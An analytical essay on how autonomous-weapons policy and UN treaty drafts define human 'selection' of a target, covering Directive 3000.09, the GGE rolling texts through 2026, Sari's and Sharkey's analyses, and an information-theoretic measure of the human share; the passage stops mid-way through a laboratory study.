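# What counts as a human selecting a target: cursor, spoken command or brain signal

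## Where the question comes from and what hangs on the answer

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Military policies and treaty proposals distinguish these weapons from others by whether a person or a machine selects the target. Selecting a target means determining which particular person, object or group the weapon will attack. The rules seldom describe what the operator, the person who gives the weapon system its commands during an attack, must do to count as having selected a target.

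Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who argue for limits on military robots. They illustrate the problem with three examples. Must the operator move a cursor over the image of a potential target? If there is only one candidate, can the operator just say "Go"? If the operator wears a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine, is a conscious decision enough?

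The operator does less in each successive example. Moving a cursor picks out one object among others. Saying "Go" only releases an attack on whatever the system has already put forward. With the brain-computer interface (BCI), a bystander could not see the operator do anything. Gubrud and Altmann thought people had greatly exaggerated the tactical advantages of such interfaces, so the BCI example is more useful as a test of wording than as a forecast.

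### The directive behind the question

The wording they were testing comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, issued on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported the following week that the directive's stated aim was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. (An engagement means carrying out an attack on a selected target.) The directive sorts weapons into two main classes. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected.

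The meaning of "select" matters a great deal because the directive lets the machine do almost everything else. A semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets, track them, identify them and "cue" the operator to them. It may also rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. The operator must still select the targets, but the glossary defines selection only as the "determination" to engage "an individual target or a specific group of targets". Gubrud and Altmann objected that this does not clarify what selection means in practice.

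Some of the vagueness arises because the directive uses "select" for machines as well as people. An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets for itself, so a definition covering both can hardly mention a hand or a voice. But "determination" is also ambiguous. It can mean making up one's mind, which the BCI example easily satisfies, or something closer to a ruling, which requires someone to do something that others could recognise as settling the matter. The words "specific group" loosen the definition further. An operator may select a column of vehicles without picking out any one vehicle, and when the column is the only thing on the screen, "Go" starts to look sufficient.

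The 2012 directive required the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It had no requirement about the act of selecting a target.

The Department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, called the result "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, but agreed that it had not radically changed the earlier policy. The glossary shortened "human operator" to "operator", but a new entry defined an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so the operator must still be human. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits it to engaging what an operator has selected, and the directive still does not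 describe how an operator selects.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again, and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The existing arguments over selection developed around the directive's 2012 and 2023 wording.

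### One attack, step by step

Suppose an armed drone circles over a road while its operator watches the camera feed from a distant console. An attack could happen as follows.

1. **Detection.** The drone's sensors pick up something warm that moves against the background. At this stage it is only a bright patch.
2. **Identification.** A person or a program establishes what the patch is. Software might compare its outline and heat pattern with a target profile, which is a stored description of, say, one type of rocket launcher, and then draw a labelled box around it on the screen. An experienced operator might simply recognise it.
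3. **Selection.** This launcher becomes the thing to attack, rather than the truck behind it or nothing at all.
4. **Approval.** If the machine proposed the launcher, a human gives the "yes" without which the attack does not happen. If the operator picked it out unprompted, there is no proposal to approve.
5. **Engagement.** The weapon aims, fires and guides its munition to the launcher.

Software can carry out every step here except approval, which is human by definition. Real systems also divide the work more finely. Gubrud and Altmann list acquisition, tracking, identification, grouping, selection, prioritization and engagement. Steps can also merge. If the software has boxed the launcher and the operator says "Go", that word seems to cover both steps 3 and 4, and it is unclear whether the operator has selected the launcher or agreed to a selection the software had already made.

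A second vocabulary describes where the human stands in this sequence, which engineers and soldiers call a loop. Human Rights Watch popularised three terms for it in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*:

- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon engages a target only after a human command.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles can work this way, because a human "yes" might come too late.
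- With the human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and engages without any human input after activation.

The loop terms describe whether the machine waits for a person, regardless of what the person contributes while it waits. All three of Gubrud and Altmann's operators are in the loop, including the one who only has a thought, so being in the loop doesn't show which of them has selected a target.

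### The law of war and "meaningful human control"

Who selects the target matters mainly because of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

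The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets. They must judge a particular object at a particular time, because a launcher may be a lawful target on an empty road and an unlawful one ten minutes later beside a full bus. If a person can select a target with just a word or a brain signal, either somebody made that judgement beforehand or nobody made it. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that a commander without enough information to judge must hold fire.

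The best-known attempt to capture what the human must contribute appeared a month before their paper. In April 2013 the British organisation Article 36, which campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, demanded "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. It named three elements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know about the area of the attack, why a particular object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and later.
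- **Action.** Starting the attack should take a positive act by a human operator.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Governments and campaigners have used the phrase widely since, without agreeing on what it means. The American directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that leaves the level open.

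Article 36 treats a positive act and information as separate elements, a distinction that the glossary's "determination" hides. The cursor and the spoken "Go" both supply a positive act. It is much less certain that a decision a machine reads from the brain is an act at all. But none of the three examples, as Gubrud and Altmann describe them, guarantees that the operator has the necessary information. An operator can place a cursor over an image without knowing why the software drew a box there.

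### Whether a weapon falls under a rule

Suppose the same drone has software that finds launchers, draws boxes around them and attacks when a person says "Go". If saying "Go" counts as selecting the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive. If it does not, the drone is autonomous and, with some exceptions, needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Horowitz pointed out in 2023, so in US policy the answer determines how much review the drone gets. Under a treaty like the one Gubrud and Altmann wanted, it would determine whether a state may own the drone.

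A capable semi-autonomous weapon and a fully autonomous one have identical hardware, and their software may be nearly identical. Gubrud and Altmann warned that turning the first into the second "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A rule that accepts a very slight human act as selection thus permits weapons that already have every capability needed to select and attack targets on their own.

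A definition of autonomous weapons would depend less on what "selection" means if it also counted other functions. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a weapon might qualify as autonomous if it performs *any* of the listed functions independently, and as fully autonomous if it performs all of them. Very simple devices such as proximity fuses and heat-seeking missiles would then need an exemption as merely "automatic". On this scheme the drone is an autonomous weapon even if the operator uses a cursor with great care, because the software tracked and identified the launcher. But the category would be so broad that it would include many remotely controlled weapons whose operators make real choices. A treaty would still need a test to separate the acceptable weapons from the rest, and that test would again be what the operator does.

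*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. An analyst in an office who clicks through a computer-generated list of targets would then face much the same question as the drone operator, even if someone else's aircraft fires the missile hours later.

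China defines autonomous weapons much more narrowly. According to Breaking Defense, Beijing tends to count as autonomous only systems that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated". A weapon that selects and attacks on its own falls outside that definition as long as someone can switch it off. For a state that holds this view, it hardly matters whether "Go" is a selection, since the rule wouldn't cover the drone either way.

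### Who answers for an error

Suppose the supposed launcher was actually a lorry carrying drainage pipes, and the attack killed its driver. If the operator selected the lorry, an inquiry starts with what the operator saw on the screen, for how long, and whether a careful person would have had doubts. If the software selected it and the operator only started the attack, attention shifts to the commander who used the system, the officials who tested and bought it, and the state they acted for.

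A loose definition of selection can hurt the operator, because it lets a military record a choice as human, and blame the operator for it, when the operator had little part in it. Under a strict definition, if the operator did not select the target and no commander had that particular target in mind, it may be hard to find anyone who made the mistake. Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent both problems by demanding that the human who selects be accountable and by refusing to let anyone use the system's technical limits as an excuse. Their demands settle who should be accountable, but not whether a person made the selection in a given attack.

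### What a political promise covers

The same uncertainty appears in diplomacy between heads of state. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that President Trump and President Xi had reached an understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it. Bessent said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. He said they also agreed that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the commitment was that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

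These are different promises. The widest version covers any military decision, and so presumably each choice of a target, but it has the AI making the decision with a human nearby. The narrowest covers only the launch of a major operation, so a general who orders an offensive satisfies it even if machines select every target from then on. "Involved", the word in the first and last versions, is weak because it describes even a person who watches a screen with a finger near the stop button.

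*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The phrase was already in use in September, when *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported on earlier talks between Xi and Trump. Given China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, it could mean only that somebody can switch the system off. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The American wording comes from Bessent's television interview.

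In an earlier and firmer understanding, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with people. The White House announced this and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The promise also had an easier subject, because very few people can decide to use nuclear weapons and the decision is hard to confuse with anything else. A conventional air campaign may involve thousands of selections by people at consoles, and a promise of human involvement means little there until someone specifies what each person has to do.

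## Selecting a target, as distinct from identifying, approving and attacking it

In the drone example, selection was one step out of five. Real armed forces rarely select a target in one step, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari shows in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose among alternatives. This requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some over the others. The First Additional Protocol uses the verb this way when it requires attackers who have a choice of military objectives to select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

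An operator who sees only one candidate on the screen can still be making a choice, because they can decline to attack. On Sari's account, Gubrud and Altmann's second operator, who has one image in view and says "Go", could be choosing, though only between attacking this object and leaving it alone.

NATO spreads the choice of target over many people. For planned attacks, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts look for objects of those kinds and build a file on each. Other staff check whether the intelligence in the file is accurate and current. Each object goes through validation, a formal review of whether it is a lawful target that the rules of engagement allow. Planners then nominate and rank the targets that pass, and the joint force commander signs a final list, which serves as an order to attack.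 Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the target on the list, a step called "positive identification". For targets that turn up unexpectedly, a small team often does the same filtering quickly.

So the drone operator who picks out the launcher may be making the last of many choices or nearly the only one, and the cursor movement looks the same either way. If the launcher was on the commander's list, other people chose it days ago and the operator only has to confirm that this is the one. Much more depends on the operator if the launcher came into view ten minutes ago.

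### Five meanings of "identify"

The main attempt to write these distinctions into an international text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The experts have argued for years over whether their definition should mention identifying a target as well as selecting it. Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in their debates:

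1. Detecting that something is there, such as a warm patch against a cold road.
2. Confirming that an object is the very one the operator chose earlier.
3. Matching an object to a target profile, and so placing it in a category such as "rocket launcher". Sari considers this the dominant sense now.
4. Deciding before launch which categories of object are targets, and writing the profiles for them.
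5. Classifying an object in law as a military objective that the attacker may strike.

A weapon that matches profiles can find a launcher, but not necessarily the particular one somebody had in mind. People decide on the categories before the weapon is launched. If "identify" includes that decision, no weapon identifies its targets entirely by itself.

"Select" can be read narrowly, as only the decision to act on what is known about an object from identifying it, or inclusively, as everything from the search for candidates to the final choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the inclusive reading in 2015, when it defined selecting as searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Sari also prefers this reading. If software finds and labels the launcher and the operator says yes, the operator has done all of the selecting on the narrow reading, but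 only part of it on the inclusive reading, because the software carried out most of the process.

### The UN drafts from 2019 to June 2026

In 2019 the experts agreed that autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. From 2024 their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The July 2024 version, which Article 36 reproduced in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), had only "select and engage". The verbs changed repeatedly after that.

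| Version | What the weapon can do without human intervention | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | Identify, select and engage a target, or support these tasks | "Identify" came in |
| 8 November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Either of the first two functions was enough, together with engagement |
| 12 May 2025 | Select and engage | "Identify" went out |
| 18 December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | "Identify" came back, with a new subparagraph 1A |
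| 5 June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | 1A now had an exclusion for specific targets and groups |

The conjunctions determine how many weapons the definition covers. With "and", a weapon must perform every function by itself to count as autonomous. Some states wanted "and" because they feared a wider definition would restrict weapons they already use lawfully. States that wanted "and/or" feared loopholes.

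"Identify" was dropped in May 2025 because the chair took "select" to include it. Many delegations were content with this, but others insisted that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting. The ICRC reversed its 2015 position and proposed restoring "identify" and defining it in terms of scanning an area and matching objects to a profile. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restored the verb but, as Sari notes, omitted the definition. A state can therefore give the verb any of the five meanings.

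### A category or a particular target

Restoring "identify" meant a state could argue that its weapon falls outside the definition because people always choose the categories and write the profiles, so the weapon doesn't identify targets without human help. The experts responded with subparagraph 1A. Under its first sentence, a weapon remains autonomous even if a human designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second sentence, which the experts added in March 2026 and reworded by June, excludes a weapon from the definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

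Telling the drone to attack the launcher parked beside the bridge determines a target, while telling it to attack rocket launchers of a certain type only sets a category. Subparagraph 1A specifies what the human has to choose but not how, so a cursor, a word or a brain signal could each pick out the launcher by the bridge.

An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals that a radar gives off. When an operator fires one at a particular radar, the seeker improves the missile's aim but does not choose between radars. The operator has determined the specific target, so this weapon is outside the definition.

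The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, also homes in on radar signals, but its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to an area the crew has set, circles there, and compares each signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives on the source without human confirmation. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The Harpy is autonomous under 1A because the crew chooses only a category of target and an area, and the weapon determines which radar to hit.

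Whether the user of a homing missile selects its target can depend on the release settings. Sari points out that if the user widens these settings so that the seeker may lock on to any radar of a certain class within a search area, the missile starts to work like a Harpy.

In the third case, software proposes each target, as Israel's Habsora system reportedly does, and a person approves or rejects it. Habsora cross-references telephone, image and location data, for example to check that a flagged phone number is at a particular address, and then alerts an analyst. Sari classes it as a decision-support system because it applies no force itself and at least one human decision comes between its output and an attack. It is much harder than in the two radar cases to tell whether that human has determined the specific target. An analyst who examines the address and rejects weak proposals has a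 good claim to have done so, but if the analyst accepts every proposal, the claim rests only on the approval.

### The loophole argument

The states that favoured "or" built an objection on this third case. It has three premises:

1. A weapon is autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, all without human intervention.
2. Selecting a target means giving the final approval to attack it.
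3. Any human "yes" counts as approval, however little thought goes into it.

If all three are true, a state can take any weapon out of the definition by adding a person who approves every proposal, even if the approval is only a formal requirement and adds no judgement.

Sari accepts that the worry is valid but rejects the remedy. If "or" brought in weapons that identify and engage targets by themselves while people make all the selection choices, those people would be choosing the targets in advance, and the second sentence of 1A would exclude the weapons again. If "or" brought in weapons that select and engage while people do all the identifying, down to the individual object, those weapons would in practice also be attacking targets that people had picked out for them. Sari would rather drop "identify" and read "select" inclusively. Premise 2 then fails, because the final approval is only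 one part of selection, and a person who gives only that approval has not taken over the whole function.

This reply defeats premise 2 but leaves the loophole open. The definition still requires a weapon to act without human intervention, and a "yes" from someone who barely looked is an intervention. By Sari's own account, people do part of the selecting for every autonomous weapon, so the definition cannot require the machine to do all of it. There must be some limit to how much selecting people can do before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous, and widening the meaning of "select" doesn't show where that limit is.

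Sari also wants to keep 1A, whose second sentence depends on whether a person "determines" the target. A state whose operator rubber-stamps targets can say that the operator determined each one by approving it. This restarts the dispute over the word "determine", as happened with "determination" in the Pentagon's directive. The loophole remains because of premise 3, which Sari's reply does not address. Rejecting that premise would require some measure of how much an approver contributes.

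### The "specific group" and the 2026 conferences

The experts held their last meeting under their mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then, the definition was paragraph 25 and the old 1A was 25(a). Before the meeting, the ICRC (2026) had called the paragraph essential and urged states not to weaken or narrow it.

Much of the argument concerned the chair's proposal to exclude a weapon from the definition only if people had determined "the moment of engagement" as well as the specific target. The extra condition would narrow the exclusion, so more weapons would count as autonomous. According to the machine-made United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target. China observed that armies have had passively triggered weapons since the First World War. Nobody can fix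 in advance the moment when such a weapon will go off, so the definition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and Singapore replied that an operator can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them.

Norway gave the most concrete account of a "specific group of targets". An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate would be a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group, because the tanks are together in one place at one time, even if nobody has singled out each one. But if an operator sends a weapon after enemy combatants A, B and C, who are in different parts of the battlefield, Norway would not call them a specific group, and the weapon would still count as autonomous.

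The last example is odd, since an operator who names three people is more exact than one who points at a convoy. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair gave a simpler test on 4 September. Under this test, a group is specific if the personnel determined it themselves, such as a particular formation that they identified. If they set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system is still autonomous. Three named combatants would seem to pass this test, contrary to Norway's reading.

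Neither Norway nor the chair gave a maximum size for a group. A battalion spread along a valley could apparently qualify, provided that somebody picked out that particular battalion. But it is hard to keep track of the members of a large group. If a fuel lorry and an ambulance have joined a convoy of tanks by the time the weapon arrives, the weapon must sort the tanks from the other vehicles, presumably by matching each one to a profile. The operator still chose a specific group, but the weapon has to do the same sorting as if it had been given only a category of target. It has to do more of this sorting when the group is larger or the flight is longer.

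The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its purpose or primary function. This is relevant to Gubrud and Altmann's warning about the software switch. A drone that can select and attack by itself would seem to meet the main part of the definition even when its operators have set it to wait for approval. It would be excluded only under 25(a), and only if the approver "determines" the specific target.

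The group adopted its report on 4 September (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). AFP reported that 128 countries were behind the text (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Their agreement was weaker than that number suggests. Türkiye joined on the understanding that paragraph 25 is merely descriptive and that the report creates no new legal obligations. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and other changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute (*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch also thought that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

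The treaty's review conference did not open those negotiations. On 20 November it decided that the experts should continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. For now, the distinction between a category and a specific target has wide diplomatic support, but no treaty establishes it.

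### Verifying the individual object

The same line affects the duty to verify targets, which already binds the parties to the First Additional Protocol. Article 57 applies this duty to "the objectives to be attacked". Sari divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, legally classifying the object, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one so classified. He calls the last part individuation.

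Sari thinks the duty applies to the individual object, not just its category. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but this does not show that the warm shape on the road is a launcher and not a lorry. He finds support in the wording of the article, in drafts going back to 1958 and in military manuals. Under Norway's manual, for example, those who plan an attack on a person are expected to locate "the right person". War crimes judgments also support this view. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific targets and found none.

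A crew that launches a Harpy is not aiming at a particular radar, so it cannot yet confirm that any radar the weapon attacks will be a lawful target. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch and that the weapon performs part of it. The size of that part depends on the weapon, and he compares two configurations.

The first is the Harpy. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble the library of signals and set how certain a match must be. The weapon then gathers signals, assesses each match and singles out the radar it will hit. Sari considers the weapon's share of the work modest. The hostile signal itself defines the category, so the weapon needs no separate judgement about what the object is. It also attacks as soon as it has a match, so it doesn't have to keep track of a chosen object among others.

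Sari models the second configuration on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets with an electro-optical sensor. In standard use, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon, so a human determines the specific target. The user's policy determines what the weapon may do if it cannot find that target, and Rafael has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible addition. Sari supposes instead that the weapon searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery. It would classify what it finds, rank the candidates, divide its attack among them and track each chosen object until impact.

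People still set the categories, the required certainty and the rules for ranking targets. But the weapon now relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its verification is only as good as those proxies. It must also track the right object from detection to impact. If it keeps adjusting its profiles or thresholds as it learns, it begins to change the legal category that people gave it.

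The ICRC believes that people must complete the legal assessment before launch. As Sari reports its argument, judgements about the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes". An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it, so people must make those judgements at or before activation. By then, they must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period of its operation, will be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on types of target, area, duration and situations of use, because nobody could make this assessment without them.

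Sari objects that the technical and legal parts of verification cannot be neatly separated. A weapon that gathers signals and matches them to a stored profile already does some of what the duty requires. More fundamentally, he argues, there is no individual object to classify when the weapon is activated. If humans must make every legal determination, and nobody can make the last one until the weapon has found something, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept. In a shorter version of his argument, *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari adds that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information during an attack, so far as feasible. He argues that in a weapon that chooses its own targets, the machine has to do that work.

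The ICRC has a better answer than Sari acknowledges. The duty is to do everything feasible to verify targets, and he himself describes it as an obligation of conduct, not of result. If a commander establishes that a small stretch of sea will contain only enemy warships for the next hour, the commander has verified every object the weapon could hit without singling any out. This approach works quite well for a weapon with a narrow target profile in a confined area. It works badly for the second configuration over a road with civilian traffic, where a commander can judge the category soundly and still know little about the next vehicle. In that case, Sari is right that verification has to continue after launch.

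His own solution lets the weapon carry out part of a duty that the Protocol addresses to people, and he sees nothing in Article 57 that limits the instruments they may use. But he would require people to take part, other things being equal, where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. He would drop this requirement if the operational disadvantage of involving people clearly outweighed the protection they offered, provided that the machine could verify targets to the required standard.

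Proportionality raises the same problem of timing, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm without knowing which radar the weapon will hit and what is next to it. Sari considers three ways to deal with this. The weapon could make the assessment itself, though most legal writers doubt that current systems can. It could break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects are at risk, which would make it far less useful. Or it could return control to an operator and provide the sensor data needed to decide, which would slow the attack. The operator would then judge an individual target, but the weapon would already have picked it out.

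## Choosing, approving and not objecting

Judging an object that a weapon has already picked out is a smaller task than picking it. People can contribute to the choice of a target in at least four ways. With the drone above the road, they would look like this:

- **Choosing from candidates.** The screen shows eight vehicles, and the operator picks one.
- **Approving one proposal.** The software puts forward a launcher, and nothing happens unless the operator says yes.
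- **Failing to veto.** The software announces that it will attack the launcher in ten seconds, and the operator lets the time run out.
- **Setting limits in advance.** Before take-off, a commander fixes the area, the hours and the types of target. The drone then attacks whatever fits, without asking anyone.

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the radio link fails, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, but one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, separates people who are part of a decision from people who oversee and correct it. An approver is part of the decision, since there is no attack without the "yes", while someone with a veto oversees it. The taxonomy adds that people in the right causal position still need the information, capacity and authority to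 make use of it.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) arranges most of these roles on a scale, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for which Gubrud and Altmann had written.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
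| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

His reasons come from psychology. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, and stress or hurry easily disrupts the slow kind. When people reason automatically, they jump to a conclusion without looking for alternatives. They make up a story to connect the fragments they have, so they can mistake farmhands loading muckrakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. They also ignore whatever is out of view, so a man firing at a wolf that is after his goats can look hostile to someone who hasn't noticed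 the wolf.

At level 3, Sharkey expects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, and he cites experimental evidence for it. At level 4, the time limit makes this bias worse, and the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the law's presumptions in favour of protecting civilians. His example is the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. He has doubts even about level 2, because a hurried operator will tend to take the top target if the program ranks its list.

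Level 1 of the scale requires the human to think, while the other levels only describe who proposes the target and who can stop the attack. An operator who fires at the first thing that moves, with no help from software, doesn't fit any level. Sharkey also lists the conditions for meaningful human control: full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active thought, enough time, and a way to abort the attack quickly. An approver watching a quiet road for 15 minutes could meet all of them, so his rejection of level 3 is a prediction about how approvers will behave, and it could be wrong for a particular interface. The case against level 4 is stronger because level 4, by definition, restricts the human's time.

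### How much each act can convey

The four roles also differ in how many possibilities the human act rules out. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing one vehicle from eight equally likely candidates conveys 3 bits, because it takes three such questions, each halving the number remaining, to identify the vehicle.

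A "yes" or "no" to a single proposal carries at most 1 bit of information on average, and less if one answer is more likely. An operator who approves 95% of proposals conveys about 0.29 bits per answer, and one who approves 99% conveys about 0.08. If the software reduced eight equally likely vehicles to one before asking, it supplied the 3 bits needed to single out the target.

A list of eight vehicles does not guarantee 3 bits either. If the software ranks them and the operator takes the top one nine times out of ten, otherwise choosing evenly among the other seven, each choice carries only about 0.75 bits. In this example, Sharkey's worry about ranked lists corresponds to losing three quarters of the information the operator could have contributed.

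A veto, like an approval, conveys at most 1 bit of information. But unlike a "yes", silence is ambiguous, because the operator may have fallen asleep or never received the message.

A commander who sets limits in advance can convey a lot of information without choosing the target. Assigning a drone to one of 64 equally likely map squares conveys 6 bits, but if the drone then finds eight suitable vehicles in that square, the commander has contributed nothing to the choice among them.

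### A measure of the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, built a measure of human responsibility on the same mathematics. The loophole argument lacked exactly this, a way to say how much an approver contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of causal responsibility as

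Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, here whether the weapon attacks an object. Y stands for the machine's variables: what it sensed, how it analysed the data and which action it selected. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. It equals the sum of each possible outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when one knows the machine's variables. The model has no other source of uncertainty, so what remains must come from the human.

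The result ranges from 0, when the machine's variables always determine the outcome, to 1, when the outcome is independent of them.

Suppose the drone's software flags as targets half of the objects it detects. The operator follows it 95% of the time, attacking 95% of the flagged objects and 5% of the others.

1. The drone attacks half of all objects, because 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Attack and no attack are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit.
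2. For somebody who knows whether the software flagged an object, the odds are 95 to 5. The remaining uncertainty, H(Z | Y), is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits.
3. The human share is 0.29 / 1 = 0.29.

If the operator follows the software 99% of the time, the share falls to 0.08. If the operator can no longer attack objects that the software has not flagged, and approves 95% of its proposals, the share falls to about 0.14, half its earlier value.

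Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model weapon whose operator and software observe different properties of an object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the software is. If the operator and the designers also have the same priorities, the human share depends mainly on whether the operator or the software is better at telling targets from other objects. The human share drops below 20% when the software is more than twice as good, and is close to zero when it is three times as good. The share rises if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious different mistakes are, because a rational operator then relies less on the software, even if it is very capable.

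In their model, it made no difference whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only veto it. Either way, the operator combines the same information and decides whether the attack goes ahead. However, the model leaves out time, so it doesn't address Sharkey's main objection to the veto.

### What people did and felt in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts by asking 60 students to play factory inspectors. The students had to accept short rectangles as intact and reject long ones as defective, but the two groups overlapped in length, so they could not be certain. Half of the students had an easy task, with little overlap, and half had a hard one, with more. A red or green square showed a classification system's judgment of each item. Every student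 worked with two systems, one right about 87% of the time and the other about 69%.

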